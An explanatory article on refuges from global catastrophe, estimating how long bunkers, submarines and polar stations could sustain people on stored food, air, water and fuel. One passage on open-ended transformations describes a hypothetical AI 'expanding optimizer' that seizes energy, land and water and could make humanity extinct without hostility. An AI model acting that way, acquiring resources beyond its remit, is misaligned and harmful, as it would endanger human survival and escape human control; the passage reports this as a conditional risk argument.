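# Survival prospects of bunkers, islands and other isolated human refuges

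## What is a refuge, and what must it do to keep humanity alive?

A refuge is a place where a group of people could survive a global catastrophe and later help humanity recover. The usual candidates are bunkers, submarines, polar stations, remote islands and sealed habitats that make their own air and food. Researchers most often define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population within months or years, according to *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which regions could best survive nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, pandemics and the loss of the electrical grid.

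The case for refuges rests on the difference between a disaster that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone. If a few people survive, they can have children and humanity may recover over centuries or millennia, whereas extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. An expensive bunker that saved a hundred people out of eight billion would be a poor investment if the aim were only to save lives. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, argued that refuges look expensive per life saved but possibly very cheap per future generation allowed to exist. How persuasive this is depends on how much weight someone gives to people who have not yet been born.

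### Purpose-built refuges and accidental ones

Beckstead, then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used the word "refuge" only for places designed to keep people alive through a catastrophe. A wider definition is more useful, because many of the places most likely to hold survivors were not designed for that.

A bunker is a hardened shelter, usually underground, and the word most often refers to the large ones that governments build. Switzerland has gone furthest in building them. Beckstead cites a count of 300,000 communal bunkers there, with room for a million more people than the population of 7.6 million and food for four and a half months. The United States spent billions of dollars during the Cold War on bunkers for its leaders, including Cheyenne Mountain and Raven Rock. Private firms sell places in smaller shelters that they say have stores for six months to five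 years.

Those periods are claims about endurance, which means how long a refuge can keep its people alive with nothing coming in from outside. Antarctic stations have housed crews for decades, but ships and aircraft bring their food and fuel, so their long occupation is little evidence of endurance.

Cold War bunkers can support their occupants only for a short time because their planners wanted to shield as many people as possible from the blast and early fallout, or to keep a government working. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, argued that these bunkers were never meant to save the species and would not suffice to do so. The planners of Mount Weather, one of the American government bunkers, at first provided only for men, who could have maintained a chain of command but could not have reproduced.

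Other places would serve as refuges by accident. An American nuclear submarine carries more than 100 people and can stay under water for more than 90 days. More than a hundred "largely uncontacted" peoples live with little or no help from the industrial economy. One of them, the Sentinelese of the Indian Ocean, apparently survived the 2004 tsunami unharmed, and Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, think they might carry on without change if the rest of humanity disappeared. New Caledonia and American Samoa kept out the 1918 influenza by quarantine and had no deaths from it. Accidental refuges have a large advantage over an empty bunker because people are already in them when the catastrophe arrives. But nobody chose a submarine's supplies, or its mix of men and women, with repopulation in mind.

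### How the proposal developed

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Matheny mainly examined the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction-level asteroid impacts, but he also suggested that refuges on Earth might be a cheaper safeguard than refuges in space. He knew of no refuge that was self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied. He relied on Hanson's argument in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007) that a permanent population of as few as 100 people in a refuge would significantly improve humanity's chances of survival.

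Hanson had asked when a few extra survivors could decide whether the species lives. His answer turns on how much people differ in their ability to withstand a disaster. Suppose they hardly differ. Then a disaster strong enough to kill nearly everyone will almost always kill everyone, and a refuge is wasted effort. Suppose instead that they differ a great deal, because some live farther away, have bigger stockpiles or enjoy better health. Hanson modelled that case with the formula

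1/D = 1/S + 1/T

where T is the population beforehand, D is the number who die, and S is the severity of the disaster, meaning the number it would kill if the supply of people were unlimited. Rearranging gives the number of survivors as T²/(S + T). A disaster whose severity equals the whole population kills half of it, and one ten times as severe still leaves one person in eleven. Killing everybody takes something vastly more violent.

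Hanson then took the statistical pattern of war deaths, in which larger wars are rarer in a regular way, and extended it to wars that would kill most of the species. If people hardly differ, the yearly chance of an event that destroys humanity was roughly one in a thousand. If they differ as in the formula, the chance of killing everyone was below one in three million, while the chance of leaving fewer than 100 people alive was about one in 500,000. Hanson assumed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that humanity needs 100 survivors living close together. On these figures, at least five out of six extinctions begin with some people still alive, but too few to recover, and a refuge might prevent extinction in those cases. The numbers deserve little trust, because no war on record comes near the scale he was projecting to, and he called the analysis "very crude". But the finding that extinction risk depends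 on how much people differ doesn't rely on these numbers, and a refuge deliberately makes some people differ from the rest.

He imagined a refuge of secret rooms deep in a mine, with supplies, a way to watch the surface and a way to block the entrance. He suggested filling it with practising hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, because 100 people cannot run an industrial society and most modern machines would soon break down.

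Jebari, a philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, developed this sketch into a more detailed design. Engineers expect complicated systems to fail in ways that nobody foresaw, so they add barriers that work whatever the cause of the failure, and he proposed refuges as a barrier of that kind for the species. Each would hold about 150 people, most of them aged 18 to 40, underground and far from cities, with indoor farms, fish tanks, a small nuclear reactor and provisions for at least a few decades. His most important change was to keep residents inside at all times, with replacements arriving every year or so after a quarantine, because people fleeing to an empty shelter could carry in a pathogen that spreads for weeks before anyone falls ill. He used the price of a missile submarine, about $2 billion, as a guide to the cost, and argued that even at ten times that price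 a refuge would cost far less than a moon colony of 80 people, which he estimated at about $700 billion.

*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) lists ten qualities that a refuge needs.

| Quality | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Isolation | Keeps out the catastrophe and its aftermath |
| Secrecy | Protects the refuge from outsiders after the catastrophe |
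| Self-sufficiency | Lets the refuge carry on without supplies |
| Continuous population | Covers catastrophes whose timing nobody can predict |
| Accessibility | Lets people get in if they are not already there |
| Desirability | Makes people want to live there |
| Pleasantness | Helps them enjoy their time inside |
| Monitoring of the outside world | Helps them plan, including when to leave |
| Sufficient founder population | Makes it possible to repopulate the world |
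| Resources for civilization | Provides seeds, tools and libraries for rebuilding |

Some of these requirements conflict. For instance, keeping a refuge secret makes it harder to reach quickly. Keeping the refuge continuously occupied eases this conflict, because the people who need to be inside are already there.

Baum and colleagues proposed surface independence, or complete isolation from conditions on the Earth's surface, as the ideal for a refuge. Such a refuge could be underground, under water or in space. Its isolation would keep out fallout, germs and looters, but residents would have to replace what the surface provides. Food would have to come from stores, plants grown under artificial light or chemical synthesis, and an underground refuge would also have to get rid of its own heat. Turchin and Green point out that islands meet the ideal only in part, since ships and aircraft can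 reach them. Refuges in space come closest to it but cost the most. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) sensibly treats off-world settlements as competing with protected food production on Earth, which keeps the planet's air pressure, gravity and accessible water.

More recent work has widened the idea of a refuge from sealed sites to whole regions. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022), Seth Baum and the geographer Vanessa Adams studied China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of Covid-19, though neither is a remote outpost in the usual sense and China is not isolated at all. Jehn and colleagues found no place on Earth that is resilient to every catastrophe they reviewed, though Australia came closest. A feature that helps in one disaster can hurt in another. For example, a large industrial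 base makes it easier to produce food without much sunlight, but it fails badly if the electrical grid goes down. Jehn (2026), the review's lead author, concludes that there would probably be too little warning to start building a private refuge once the danger was clear, so the builder has to choose a location before knowing what the refuge must withstand.

### Four conditions

For a refuge to keep the species going through a catastrophe, four things have to be true together:

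1. The refuge's endurance exceeds the duration of lethal conditions.
2. Enough people survive to continue the species.
3. The world outside becomes liveable again.
4. Nothing reaches in and destroys the refuge.

How long a refuge must last depends on the danger. A crew that can stay under water for ninety days would outlast the worst weeks of radioactive fallout but not several years of failed harvests. A refuge also needs enough people to meet the minimum viable population, which is the smallest isolated population with a given chance of surviving for a given time. Those people must be able to reproduce, so a bunker holding only men could not sustain a population however much food it had.

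The outside world may remain unliveable after lethal conditions end. People might be able to walk outside unharmed and still starve, because the soil is bare or the growing season too short. They need somewhere to farm and raise children. A few hundred people in a sealed space could put off that need, but probably not forever, because their machines would wear out and they would have no factory to replace them. Researchers who study refuges also worry that looters, infected refugees, floods or autonomous weapons could get in.

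A refuge that met all four conditions might still not be worth building. Beckstead described building one as a bet that a catastrophe will occur, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will be able to help civilization recover when people outside could not. His main argument against relying on refuges is that if many people survive elsewhere, a refuge can work as intended and still make no difference.

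### Catastrophes that end and changes that do not

The outside world may not become liveable again, but planners have mostly considered bounded catastrophes, whose lethal conditions fade with time so that survivors can eventually come out. Jebari gives the example of a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon that would spread radioactive cobalt-60 and, by his estimate, leave an area lethal for about 60 years. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.26 years, so less than one part in 2,500 remains after 60 years. No such weapon is publicly known to have been built, and Beckstead doubts that one could spread its cobalt evenly enough to kill everyone. Still, the example gives refuge builders a target of about 60 years. Jebari's own design would have to last longer to meet it, since the reactor he had in mind runs for 30 years without refuelling.

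An open-ended transformation is a change to the environment that continues or grows, so it never becomes safe to come out. Global warming could in principle be temporary or open-ended. Turchin and Green describe people sitting out a period of extreme heat on mountainous polar islands and repopulating the rest of the planet if temperatures later return to normal. But their short list of catastrophes that might defeat even good shelters on Earth includes massive, irreversible warming. Extra stores do not solve a problem of that kind, because they would run out while it was still unsafe to leave, whether they lasted 30 years or 300.

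A transformation can also be open-ended because something keeps driving it, and one possible driver is artificial intelligence. An expanding optimizer is an AI system, or an economy run by AI systems, that searches for the actions that best serve some objective and keeps acquiring energy, matter and land to pursue it. More power stations and computers can help it achieve almost any goal, whether proving theorems or manufacturing goods. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this argument but stresses that it is conditional, since much depends on the system and the constraints on it, and not every capable AI must seek power. An expanding optimizer could kill people without being hostile to them, just as builders kill frogs when they drain a marsh to put up houses. It could cover farmland with solar plants and factories, draw off the fresh water, or let heat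 build up in the air, and people could die because human bodies and crops tolerate a much narrower range of conditions than machines do.

Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that extinction must be argued for separately. People live almost everywhere and some of them would adapt, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why preservation and recovery would fail as well. That explanation has to account for refuges. Beckstead counted runaway AI among the disasters that people in refuges would not survive, because he pictured a powerful hostile force that could easily destroy them. An expanding optimizer with no interest in people could defeat a refuge without attacking it, by continuing to use the land, water and air that the occupants would need when they came out.

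## How long could people live in a bunker?

Most existing bunkers can support their occupants for between a few days and a month. Private firms quote periods of a year or more, but these are sales claims. Concrete can stand for decades, so how long people could stay depends on their supplies of air, water, food and fuel, and on whether their machines keep running.

### What existing bunkers can hold

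Switzerland has about 370,000 civilian shelters. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS) says in its shelter strategy, *Dachstrategie Schutzbauten* (2025), that they have more places than the country has residents, though some areas fall short. Many are concrete rooms under homes, which the owners use as cellars, workshops or garages in peacetime. Each person gets at least one square metre of floor and 2.5 cubic metres of space, according to *Grosse Schutzräume*, a BABS guide to shelters for 200 to 800 people. These larger shelters have a water tank, a simple kitchen and at least one dry toilet for every 30 people.

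Occupants of Swiss bunkers bring their own food and medicines, and BABS advises households to keep enough food for several days. Beckstead's figure of four and a half months of food therefore doesn't describe the present system. BABS considers stays of days or even weeks technically possible, but expects people to go in only when the danger is acute and to stay briefly.

Finland and Sweden run similar systems. Finnish law requires shelters in buildings with more than 1,200 square metres of floor space, according to *Preparedness in their blood*, an article from Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in 2023 that a Finnish government census found 91% of shelters could withstand conventional weapons and 83% could also protect people from gas or nuclear emergencies. In 2026 about 2,000 people took part in a civil defence exercise in the city of Kuopio,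 the largest in Europe according to Бережна (2026), *Сховали ціле місто в бункер*. Sweden has about 64,000 shelters, according to Krisinformation.se's *Civil defence shelter*. The official Swedish guidance, MCF's *Good to know about civil defence shelters*, tells people to expect interruptions to water, power and heating, and to bring their own food.

Government bunkers hold far fewer people, but for longer. West Germany built one for its leaders in an old railway tunnel in the Ahr valley, with 936 bedrooms and no places for their families. East Germany's army also had a bunker.

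Endurance figures for American government bunkers such as Cheyenne Mountain are harder to check. The bunker under the Greenbrier resort in West Virginia, which would have housed members of Congress, closed after a journalist exposed it. Officials classify much of the information about the others, and Beckstead cites a report that even members of Congress could not get the full plans.

The private figures come from two American companies, Vivos and Radius Engineering, and are more than ten years old. By November 2012 Vivos had received about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places, but had finished only one shelter, in Indiana.

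| Bunker | Places | Endurance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss shelters | About 9 million | Days, possibly weeks | Official design, BABS |
| Finnish shelters | 4.8 million | – | Official count, Havtil |
| Swedish shelters | About 7 million | At least three days | Official guidance, MCF |
| West German government bunker | 936 bedrooms | 30 days | Design; 18-day exercise in 1966 |
| East German army bunker | 500 | 28 days | Guide's account, Otte |
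| Vivos | 1,000 per site | One year of food | Company claim, Beckstead |
| Radius Engineering | 8 to 200 per shelter | Six months to five years | Company claim, Beckstead |

The West German bunker had the longest trial of those in the table. In October 1966 officials moved in for Fallex 66, a NATO exercise in which they practised governing during a war. Hollunder (2016), in *Dokumentationsstätte Regierungsbunker*, counts 1,500 officials and soldiers, including 44 members of parliament, while another account gives 1,200 people inside. The exercise is good evidence that a large staff could live and work underground for two and a half weeks, but weaker evidence that their stores would have lasted 30 days.

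### Getting the doors shut in time

Stored supplies don't help people who can't get inside before the danger arrives. The best evidence on this comes from Lucerne, where voters in 1969 narrowly approved a plan to make a new motorway tunnel under the Sonnenberg hill double as a shelter for 20,000 people, about a third of the city. The plan won 53.8% of the vote, according to Stadt Luzern's *Redimensionierung, Umnutzung und Rückbau der Grossschutzraumanlage „Sonnenbergtunnel“* (2005), the city's later proposal to scale the shelter down.

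In peacetime, cars would use the Sonnenberg bunker's two tubes. If war threatened, staff would seal the tubes with four concrete doors, each 1.5 metres thick and weighing 350 tonnes, and fill them with bunks in compartments for 64 people. A seven-storey cavern in the rock held an emergency hospital, a command post and the ventilation plant, with room for 700 staff. Herzog (2022), in *Sonnenberg bunker is drawing attention due to the war in Ukraine*, reports that the generators had fuel for two weeks. The public would have brought their own food, which they could not have heated, and queued for rationed water.

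The authorities tested the scheme once, in November 1987, in an exercise called Operation Ant. They closed the motorway and gave themselves a week to set up 10,000 bunks in one of the tubes. The trolleys carrying the bunks got stuck in the narrow corridors. Swissinfo's *The forgotten underground world of Swiss bunkers* reports that the teams apparently had no radio contact and had to run up and down the tunnels to talk to one another. The teams completed only a quarter of the planned set-up.

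Officially, the test of the doors succeeded, but several participants told Zora Schelbert, who guides visitors round the site, that one door would not close properly. According to another Swissinfo report, the doors did not shut properly and the faults went unrepaired for lack of money. A gap would have been serious, because Swiss shelters keep poisoned air out by holding the pressure inside slightly above the pressure outside.

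Even if the exercise had gone perfectly, only half the planned occupants would have had beds after a week. At the teams' actual pace, preparing one tube would have taken about four weeks. Chernobyl had exploded the year before, and people involved in the exercise saw that they would have needed the shelter much sooner. The city first cut the capacity to 17,000. It later faced refurbishment costs of about 10 million francs and upkeep of about 250,000 francs a year. In 2002 it decided to give up the tubes and shelter 2,000 people in the cavern. Herzog reports that staff could house that many within 24 hours.

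Ordinary shelters also take time to prepare, since their owners fill them with cars and furniture. Swiss owners must be able to clear and equip theirs within five days, Finnish owners within 72 hours and Swedish owners within 48. Those deadlines suit a war that follows weeks of tension, but a missile attack might give less than an hour's warning. Beckstead raises the same worry about American government bunkers. Jebari's proposal to keep a refuge permanently occupied avoids the problem, but someone would have to pay people to live underground in peacetime.

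### Food and water

Food is the easiest supply to calculate. An adult who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day needs 876,000 a year. Dry grain supplies about 3,600 kilocalories per kilogram, so one person needs about 240 kilograms a year, and 100 people need about 120 tonnes for five years.

The grain would fill a room about eight metres square and two and a half metres high, and would cost tens of thousands of dollars at a few hundred dollars a tonne. Dry wheat stays edible for decades in cool, airtight containers. The occupants would also need cooking fuel, beans, fat, salt and vitamins, because people who live on stored grain alone develop scurvy within months.

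A private refuge for 100 people can store more food per person than a national shelter programme could easily manage. Five years of grain for one person takes up about 1.6 cubic metres, well over half the space a Swiss shelter provides per person. A single year's supply for Switzerland's 9 million residents would weigh more than two million tonnes.

The water tank in a larger Swiss shelter provides each person with five litres a day for two weeks. At that ration, 100 people would use about 910 tonnes in five years, more than seven times the weight of their grain. A refuge built to last for years would almost certainly need a well or a way to recycle its water. A well is cheap by comparison, but its pump needs power, and fallout or chemicals could contaminate a shallow one.

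### Air

Each person breathes out about half a cubic metre of carbon dioxide a day. The time a sealed room takes to reach a given concentration is

days = (C × V) / (0.5 × N)

where C is the concentration as a fraction, V is the volume of air in cubic metres and N is the number of people. Take 100 people in 10,000 cubic metres of air. They reach 2% when they have added 200 cubic metres of carbon dioxide, and at 50 cubic metres a day that takes four days. At 2% people breathe harder and many get headaches, and at around 10% they soon lose consciousness. Oxygen would still be at about 18.5% on the fourth day, down from 21%, so the build-up of carbon dioxide becomes dangerous well before the oxygen runs out.

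Those 100 people have 100 cubic metres of air each. In a full Swiss shelter each person has 2.5, and by the same formula carbon dioxide would reach 2% after about two and a half hours without ventilation. The occupants therefore need the ventilator far more urgently than any stored supplies.

Most bunkers draw in air from outside. About one cubic metre per person per hour keeps carbon dioxide near 2%, and a small fan can deliver that for 100 people. Swiss ventilators also have a hand crank, so they work without electricity. If the authorities warn of gas or germs, the occupants route the air through an extra filter. The filter doesn't remove carbon dioxide or add oxygen, so the shelter still needs breathable air outside. A large fire overhead could fill the intake with smoke and carbon monoxide.

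A refuge with full surface independence could not use outside air. Lithium hydroxide can absorb the carbon dioxide people exhale, but each person needs about a kilogram of it per day. Over five years, 100 people would need about 180 tonnes of lithium hydroxide and about 150 tonnes of oxygen. Each of these weighs more than the grain. Staying sealed in for years therefore requires machines that clean and replenish the air, as submarines have, and a power supply to run them.

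### Fuel, filters, medicines and spare parts

If a bunker uses 200 watts per person for fans, pumps, lights and refrigeration, which is a modest assumption, 100 people would need a steady 20 kilowatts. Growing food indoors would take far more. To supply 20 kilowatts, a diesel generator would burn about 145 litres a day, or about 265,000 litres in five years. Diesel can spoil within a year or so unless someone treats and filters it.

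At that load, the engine would also use about five times as much oxygen as the 100 people, so it needs its own intake and exhaust and can't run in a completely sealed bunker. Jebari's design avoids both problems by using a small nuclear reactor.

On the same assumption, a shelter with a year of food for 1,000 people would need about 530,000 litres of diesel to last the year, unless it had another source of power. Buyers could ask private operators how much fuel a shelter stores, since the fuel may run out before the food.

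Unused filters and fans last a long time. BABS gives the built-in components of Swiss shelters a standby life of 40 years, but some could be 55 years old before anyone changes them, because inspections can be ten years apart and owners then have five years to replace old parts. In an occupied bunker, a fan might run for 8,760 hours a year. A diesel generator usually needs a major overhaul after something like 10,000 to 30,000 hours, and five years of continuous running is almost 44,000 hours, so the occupants would need spare engines, parts and somebody who could fit them.

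A healthy 25-year-old may need no medicine for years, while a person with type 1 diabetes can die within days or weeks without insulin, which keeps for only two or three years even in a refrigerator. A public shelter open to the whole neighbourhood would have several such people. Jebari's refuge, with a chosen crew of mostly younger adults, would have fewer, though accidents, infections and childbirth would still use up medical supplies.

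### Which stock runs out first?

People in a small Swiss shelter would probably use up the supplies they carried in within days, because these shelters generally lack the kitchens and water systems of larger ones. In a larger shelter, food would probably run out first, but if the mains failed, the two-week water tank would set the limit, because people can live for weeks without food but only days without water. If the power failed and nobody turned the ventilation crank, bad air would force people out within hours.

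The original Sonnenberg shelter had fuel for two weeks, and the 20,000 people in its closed motorway tubes would have needed powered ventilation. "So after two weeks, no more food, no more water, no more power," Schelbert says in NPR's *Switzerland is a neutral nation but has more nuclear bunkers*. She also doubts that people would have coped with one another for that long, and notes that the bunker had prison places for 16.

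Government bunkers with generators and a month of supplies would probably run short of fuel and food at about the same time, because their planners stocked both to last the same period. Private shelters are the most likely to fail for lack of fuel or a spare part while they still have plenty of food, because food is the cheapest long-term supply and the easiest to advertise.

Planners settled on stays of weeks mainly because of fallout. Swiss officials expected that a nuclear war would probably miss their country but send fallout across the border. The radiation from fresh fallout drops by a factor of about ten each time its age increases sevenfold. After two days it is about a hundredth of its level one hour after the explosion, and after two weeks about a thousandth. If an hour outdoors would be fatal at first, it would take about 1,000 hours to receive the same dose at the two-week rate,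 so people could make short trips outside for food and water.

Most of the radiation dose from a bomb's fallout comes early, so two weeks in a shelter that cuts radiation by a factor of 500, as Herzog says the Swiss ones should, would save many lives. Schelbert told Swissinfo that there is no point in going underground for a few weeks because the radiation lasts much longer. Some of it does, since caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half its strength, but the later dose is smaller.

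Cost pushes planners the same way, and BABS describes its shelters as deliberately simple. It also assumes that occupants will come out to a country that still has farms, shops and a working water supply, or at least neighbouring countries that can send help.

A group of 100 people could probably stock a bunker for five years if it had a well and the air outside were breathable. Grain would be a small part of the cost, and breakdowns would be a greater worry than hunger. Waiting out the 60 years that Jebari derives from the cobalt bomb would take about 1,440 tonnes of grain for the same group, and much of it would lose its food value before they ate it. A refuge that has to last that long must grow its own food.

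## How long could a submarine or a polar station last without supplies?

A nuclear submarine would usually run out of food first. Its normal stores could keep the crew alive for three or four months, or about seven if the crew packs extra food and rations it. The American station at the South Pole would run out of fuel first. It could probably operate for a little over a year on full tanks, or perhaps three years if the crew shut most of it down.

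### What a submarine makes for itself

A submarine's nuclear reactor needs no air, unlike a bunker's diesel generator. The reactor's heat makes steam that drives the propeller and the generators, and the sea carries away the leftover heat.

The crew can use that electricity to make oxygen and fresh water. According to *How Do Submariners Breathe Underwater, For 90 Days?* (Harris 2014), a teaching sheet for the Submarine Force Museum in Connecticut, a distiller or a fine membrane removes the salt from seawater, and a current of 350 to 1,050 amperes then splits some of the fresh water into oxygen and hydrogen. The crew breathes the oxygen, stores any surplus in flasks outside the hull and disposes of the hydrogen. A crew of 140 breathes about 115 kilograms of oxygen a day. Producing that much takes about 130 litres of water a day and a steady 30 kilowatts or so, a tiny share of the many megawatts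 a submarine's reactor produces.

Machines called scrubbers remove the carbon dioxide. Air passes through monoethanolamine, an alkaline liquid that absorbs the gas. Heating the liquid drives the gas out, a compressor pushes the gas overboard, and the liquid goes back to absorb more. Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), counted carbon dioxide as a limit on endurance because they believed that submarines remove it with chemicals that cannot be reused. Lithium hydroxide cannot be reused, but the liquid Harris describes mostly can, and needs only topping up.

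The resulting air is breathable but not clean. Sinquin, Sachot and colleagues (2025), in *Submarine Indoor Air Quality and Crew Health*, reviewed 24 studies and found raised levels of carbon dioxide, solvent vapours, fine particles and airborne microbes. One clinical report linked a new case of asthma to poor air on a boat that used monoethanolamine. A large study of American submariners found no more deaths than in the general population, but navies pick healthy recruits, which favours submariners in the comparison. Nobody has tested the effects of breathing this air continuously for several years.

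### Food and the longest patrols

The Royal Navy's *HMS Vanguard (S28)* lists food as the only limit on the submarine's range, since the crew can make air and water. A submarine usually sails with about 90 days of supplies, and the fresh produce is gone within three weeks, according to an opinion article in UK Defence Journal.

Britain's four Vanguard-class submarines carry its nuclear missiles and have crews of about 140 each. The navy designed their patrols to last 70 to 90 days, but Forces News' *Preserve peace, prevent war* cites reports that each of the last nine patrols exceeded five months, because too few boats were fit to take over.

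| Submarine | Days on patrol | Return |
|---|---|---|
| HMS Vigilant | 195 | 2023 |
| HMS Vanguard | 204 | March 2025 |
| Vanguard class, boat not named | Over 200 | October 2025 |
| HMS Vanguard | 205 | April 2026 |
| HMS Vengeance | 217 | November 2026 |

The first two figures come from Defence Industry Europe's *HMS Vanguard completes longest strategic deterrent patrol in Royal Navy history*, the third from UK Defence Journal, and the fourth from Chomsky's *Royal Navy submarine HMS Vanguard returns after 205-day patrol*. According to Altman and Newdick's *This Is What Submarine HMS Vengeance Looks Like* (2026), the longest patrol ran from 12 April to 15 November.

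Turchin and Green wrote that no submarine was known to have stayed under water for more than three months, but USS Pennsylvania had already spent 140 days on patrol in 2014. Longer absences from port are on record, but they are not comparable to a continuous patrol. HMS Audacious spent 363 days away from its base, including planned maintenance and changes of crew (Royal Navy, 2023).

The British crews managed by filling unused spaces with provisions. According to Chomsky, the boats are designed to carry about four months of food. At NASA's astronaut allowance of 1.7 kilograms per person per day, 140 people eat about 52 tonnes in 217 days. That isn't much for a 15,000-tonne boat, but a warship has little spare room.

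*Crew members on Royal Navy nuclear submarine left with 'low supplies'* (Evans, 2024) relays an unnamed source's account to The Sun of a six-month patrol that nearly ran out of food after a planned resupply at sea never happened. Officers asked the crew to hand in their chocolate and sweets, and told off-duty sailors to sleep to burn fewer calories. Medical staff feared that exhausted people would make fatal mistakes. If the account is right, a crew in a catastrophe would be in trouble at about six months, and some of the long patrols may have relied on deliveries that a refuge could not expect.

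A catastrophe would also catch most submarines partway through a patrol. Turchin and Green guess that 35 to 70 nuclear submarines are at sea at any moment. A boat that left with 120 days of food has 60 days' worth left halfway through its patrol. If disaster had struck in early November 2026, the crew of HMS Vengeance would have had very little food left.

### Turning a submarine into a refuge

Turchin and Green proposed converting submarines into refuges. They chose the American Ohio class, which carries missiles and a crew of 155, because navies build such boats to survive a nuclear war on their own and because the United States planned to start retiring them in 2029. Shipyards would replace the weapons with food, seeds, tools and books. An international crew would sail the boat, perhaps under the United Nations flag, and change over every three months until a catastrophe came. They suggested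 painting the boat yellow and fitting it with a signal, which the crew could switch off, to identify it to navies as harmless.

They also sketched cheaper and grander versions, with these estimates:

| Option | People | Endurance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing military submarines | About 1,000 in ten boats | 3–4 months | None |
| The same, with seeds, tools and more women in the crews | About 1,000 | 4 months | $1–100 million |
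| One old submarine, converted | 100–300 | 6 months | About $1 billion |
| One new submarine built as a refuge | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion |
| One giant "ark" | 2,000–5,000 | 10–100 years | $20 billion |
| Ten new submarines, each with a port island | 2,000–5,000 | 50 years | $200 billion |

The cost estimates are rough. Turchin and Green put the newest American missile submarine at $6 billion, so $2 billion for a new refuge looks too low. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the ark, which would be about 20 times the size of the largest submarine ever built, might cost $100 billion.

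The endurance of the converted boat is harder to pin down, because the same paper also argues for five years. An Ohio carries 24 missiles of 59 tonnes each, or 1,416 tonnes. If the crew replaced them with supplies and used 5 kilograms per person per day, the stores would last

1,416,000 / (155 × 5) ≈ 1,827 days

which is five years. This treats weight as the constraint, but supplies are bulkier than missiles. A Trident missile fills about 47 cubic metres, so 24 of them leave room for some 1,100 cubic metres. Packed food and spare parts at half a tonne per cubic metre would come to about 565 tonnes, or two years at the same rate of use. A plainer diet brings five years back within reach. The 240 kilograms of grain a year that would feed one person in a bunker comes to 186 tonnes for this crew over five years, and it would fit in six of the missile tubes.

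The crew could carry enough food, so maintenance would limit how long the submarine could last. Turchin and Green accept that five years is about the longest a submarine can go without an overhaul in port. Seaweed and barnacles grow on the hull, salt water corrodes it, and pumps and valves wear out. Turchin and Green propose parking the submarine in deep water to reduce wear on its engines, letting it float on the surface once the air is safe, and carrying spare parts and metal 3-D printers.

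Experience since 2017 makes five years look optimistic. HMS Vengeance came home after seven months covered in algae, streaked with rust and missing many of its sound-absorbing tiles. A refuge needs the tiles less than a warship does, and growth on the hull mostly slows a boat down, but growth inside the seawater pipes can restrict the reactor's cooling. The submarine that relieved it had to turn back to port with a fault, delaying the changeover by at least a week. The Sunday Post reports that the navy has taken parts from some submarines to keep others running, which a crew cut off from port could do only by giving up another boat.

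The reactor fuel would last much longer than the crew's food. HMS Vigilant now has enough fuel for the rest of its working life, according to the Royal Navy's *HMS Vigilant (S30)*. HMS Vanguard's reactor was designed to be refuelled only once, but the Ministry of Defence ordered a second refuelling because engineers had found microscopic cracks in similar fuel rods at a test reactor in Scotland, Janes reported. The refit took seven and a half years instead of the planned three, even in a country with a working nuclear industry, and survivors could not do such work at all.

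A converted Ohio-class submarine would start with these problems, since it would be retired at the end of its planned life. A fairer estimate of its endurance is between six months and two years, not five years, unless it had an unusually thorough overhaul first.

A submarine's crew would eventually have to land. Turchin and Green divide a catastrophe into an impact, which calls for a strong hull, and a period of contamination, which calls for patience and space. They propose giving each submarine an uninhabited "port island" with docks, stores and fertile ground. The crew would explore it with drones and make short expeditions in protective suits, then dock and use the submarine's reactor to power a settlement. Their examples include Kerguelen and South Georgia in the far south, but neither has much farmland, and South Georgia is mostly ice and mountain. An empty island could offer shelter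 and a mooring but not repairs, because overhauling a submarine takes a dock with cranes, steel, skilled workers and a steady supply of parts.

They put the chance that such a refuge would secure human survival at between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on the event. They also say refuges would be no use if a badly damaged biosphere did not recover within 10 to 50 years. A submarine could get people through the first months of a limited catastrophe, but the survivors would then have to move to land that had already recovered.

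### A winter at the South Pole

About 1,000 people spend the winter in Antarctica, at some 40 stations. McMurdo, the largest, has roughly 150 to 200. Concordia, a French and Italian station on the inland plateau, has about a dozen. Winter crews have more room than submariners and can go outside for clean air, but they depend on diesel. The United States ran a small nuclear reactor at McMurdo from 1962 but shut it down ten years later after repeated faults.

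Amundsen-Scott, the American station at the South Pole, has a winter crew of a little over 40. The last aircraft usually leaves in mid-February and the next arrives in late October or early November, so the crew goes more than eight months a year without deliveries. Winter temperatures average about −60°C, cold enough to thicken aircraft fuel and stiffen hydraulics. Pilots have made only a few winter landings, all to evacuate sick people. In 1999 the station's only doctor found a lump in her breast and had to treat herself with drugs dropped by parachute.

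The station's main tanks hold about 1.7 million litres of fuel, which arrives from McMurdo by ski-equipped aircraft and tractor train. McMurdo gets its own from a tanker that comes once a year behind an icebreaker. At about 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity per litre, full tanks would yield 6 million kilowatt-hours. The station, with its telescopes and laboratories, draws something like 600 kilowatts, so the fuel would last

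6,000,000 / 600 = 10,000 hours

or nearly 14 months. If the last plane left in mid-February and none ever returned, the tanks would run dry in April of the following year, a few weeks after the Sun had set for six months.

The crew would anticipate the fuel shortage and cut back. If they switched off the science equipment, closed most of the building and kept power use to 200 kilowatts, the same fuel would last more than three years. That is an upper estimate, because some of the fuel might be needed for heating, and nobody has kept the station warm through several winters on so little.

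Food would probably last longer than fuel. The crew needs about ten tonnes of dry food a year, roughly one planeload, and can store food frozen outdoors. Managers already stock more than a winter's worth in case the spring flights come late. Water depends on the generators, because the station uses their waste heat to melt it from a well in the ice. If the generators stopped, the crew would lose light, heat and running water, and at −60°C they would survive for days rather than months. A fire or a broken generator could cause this even with full fuel tanks.

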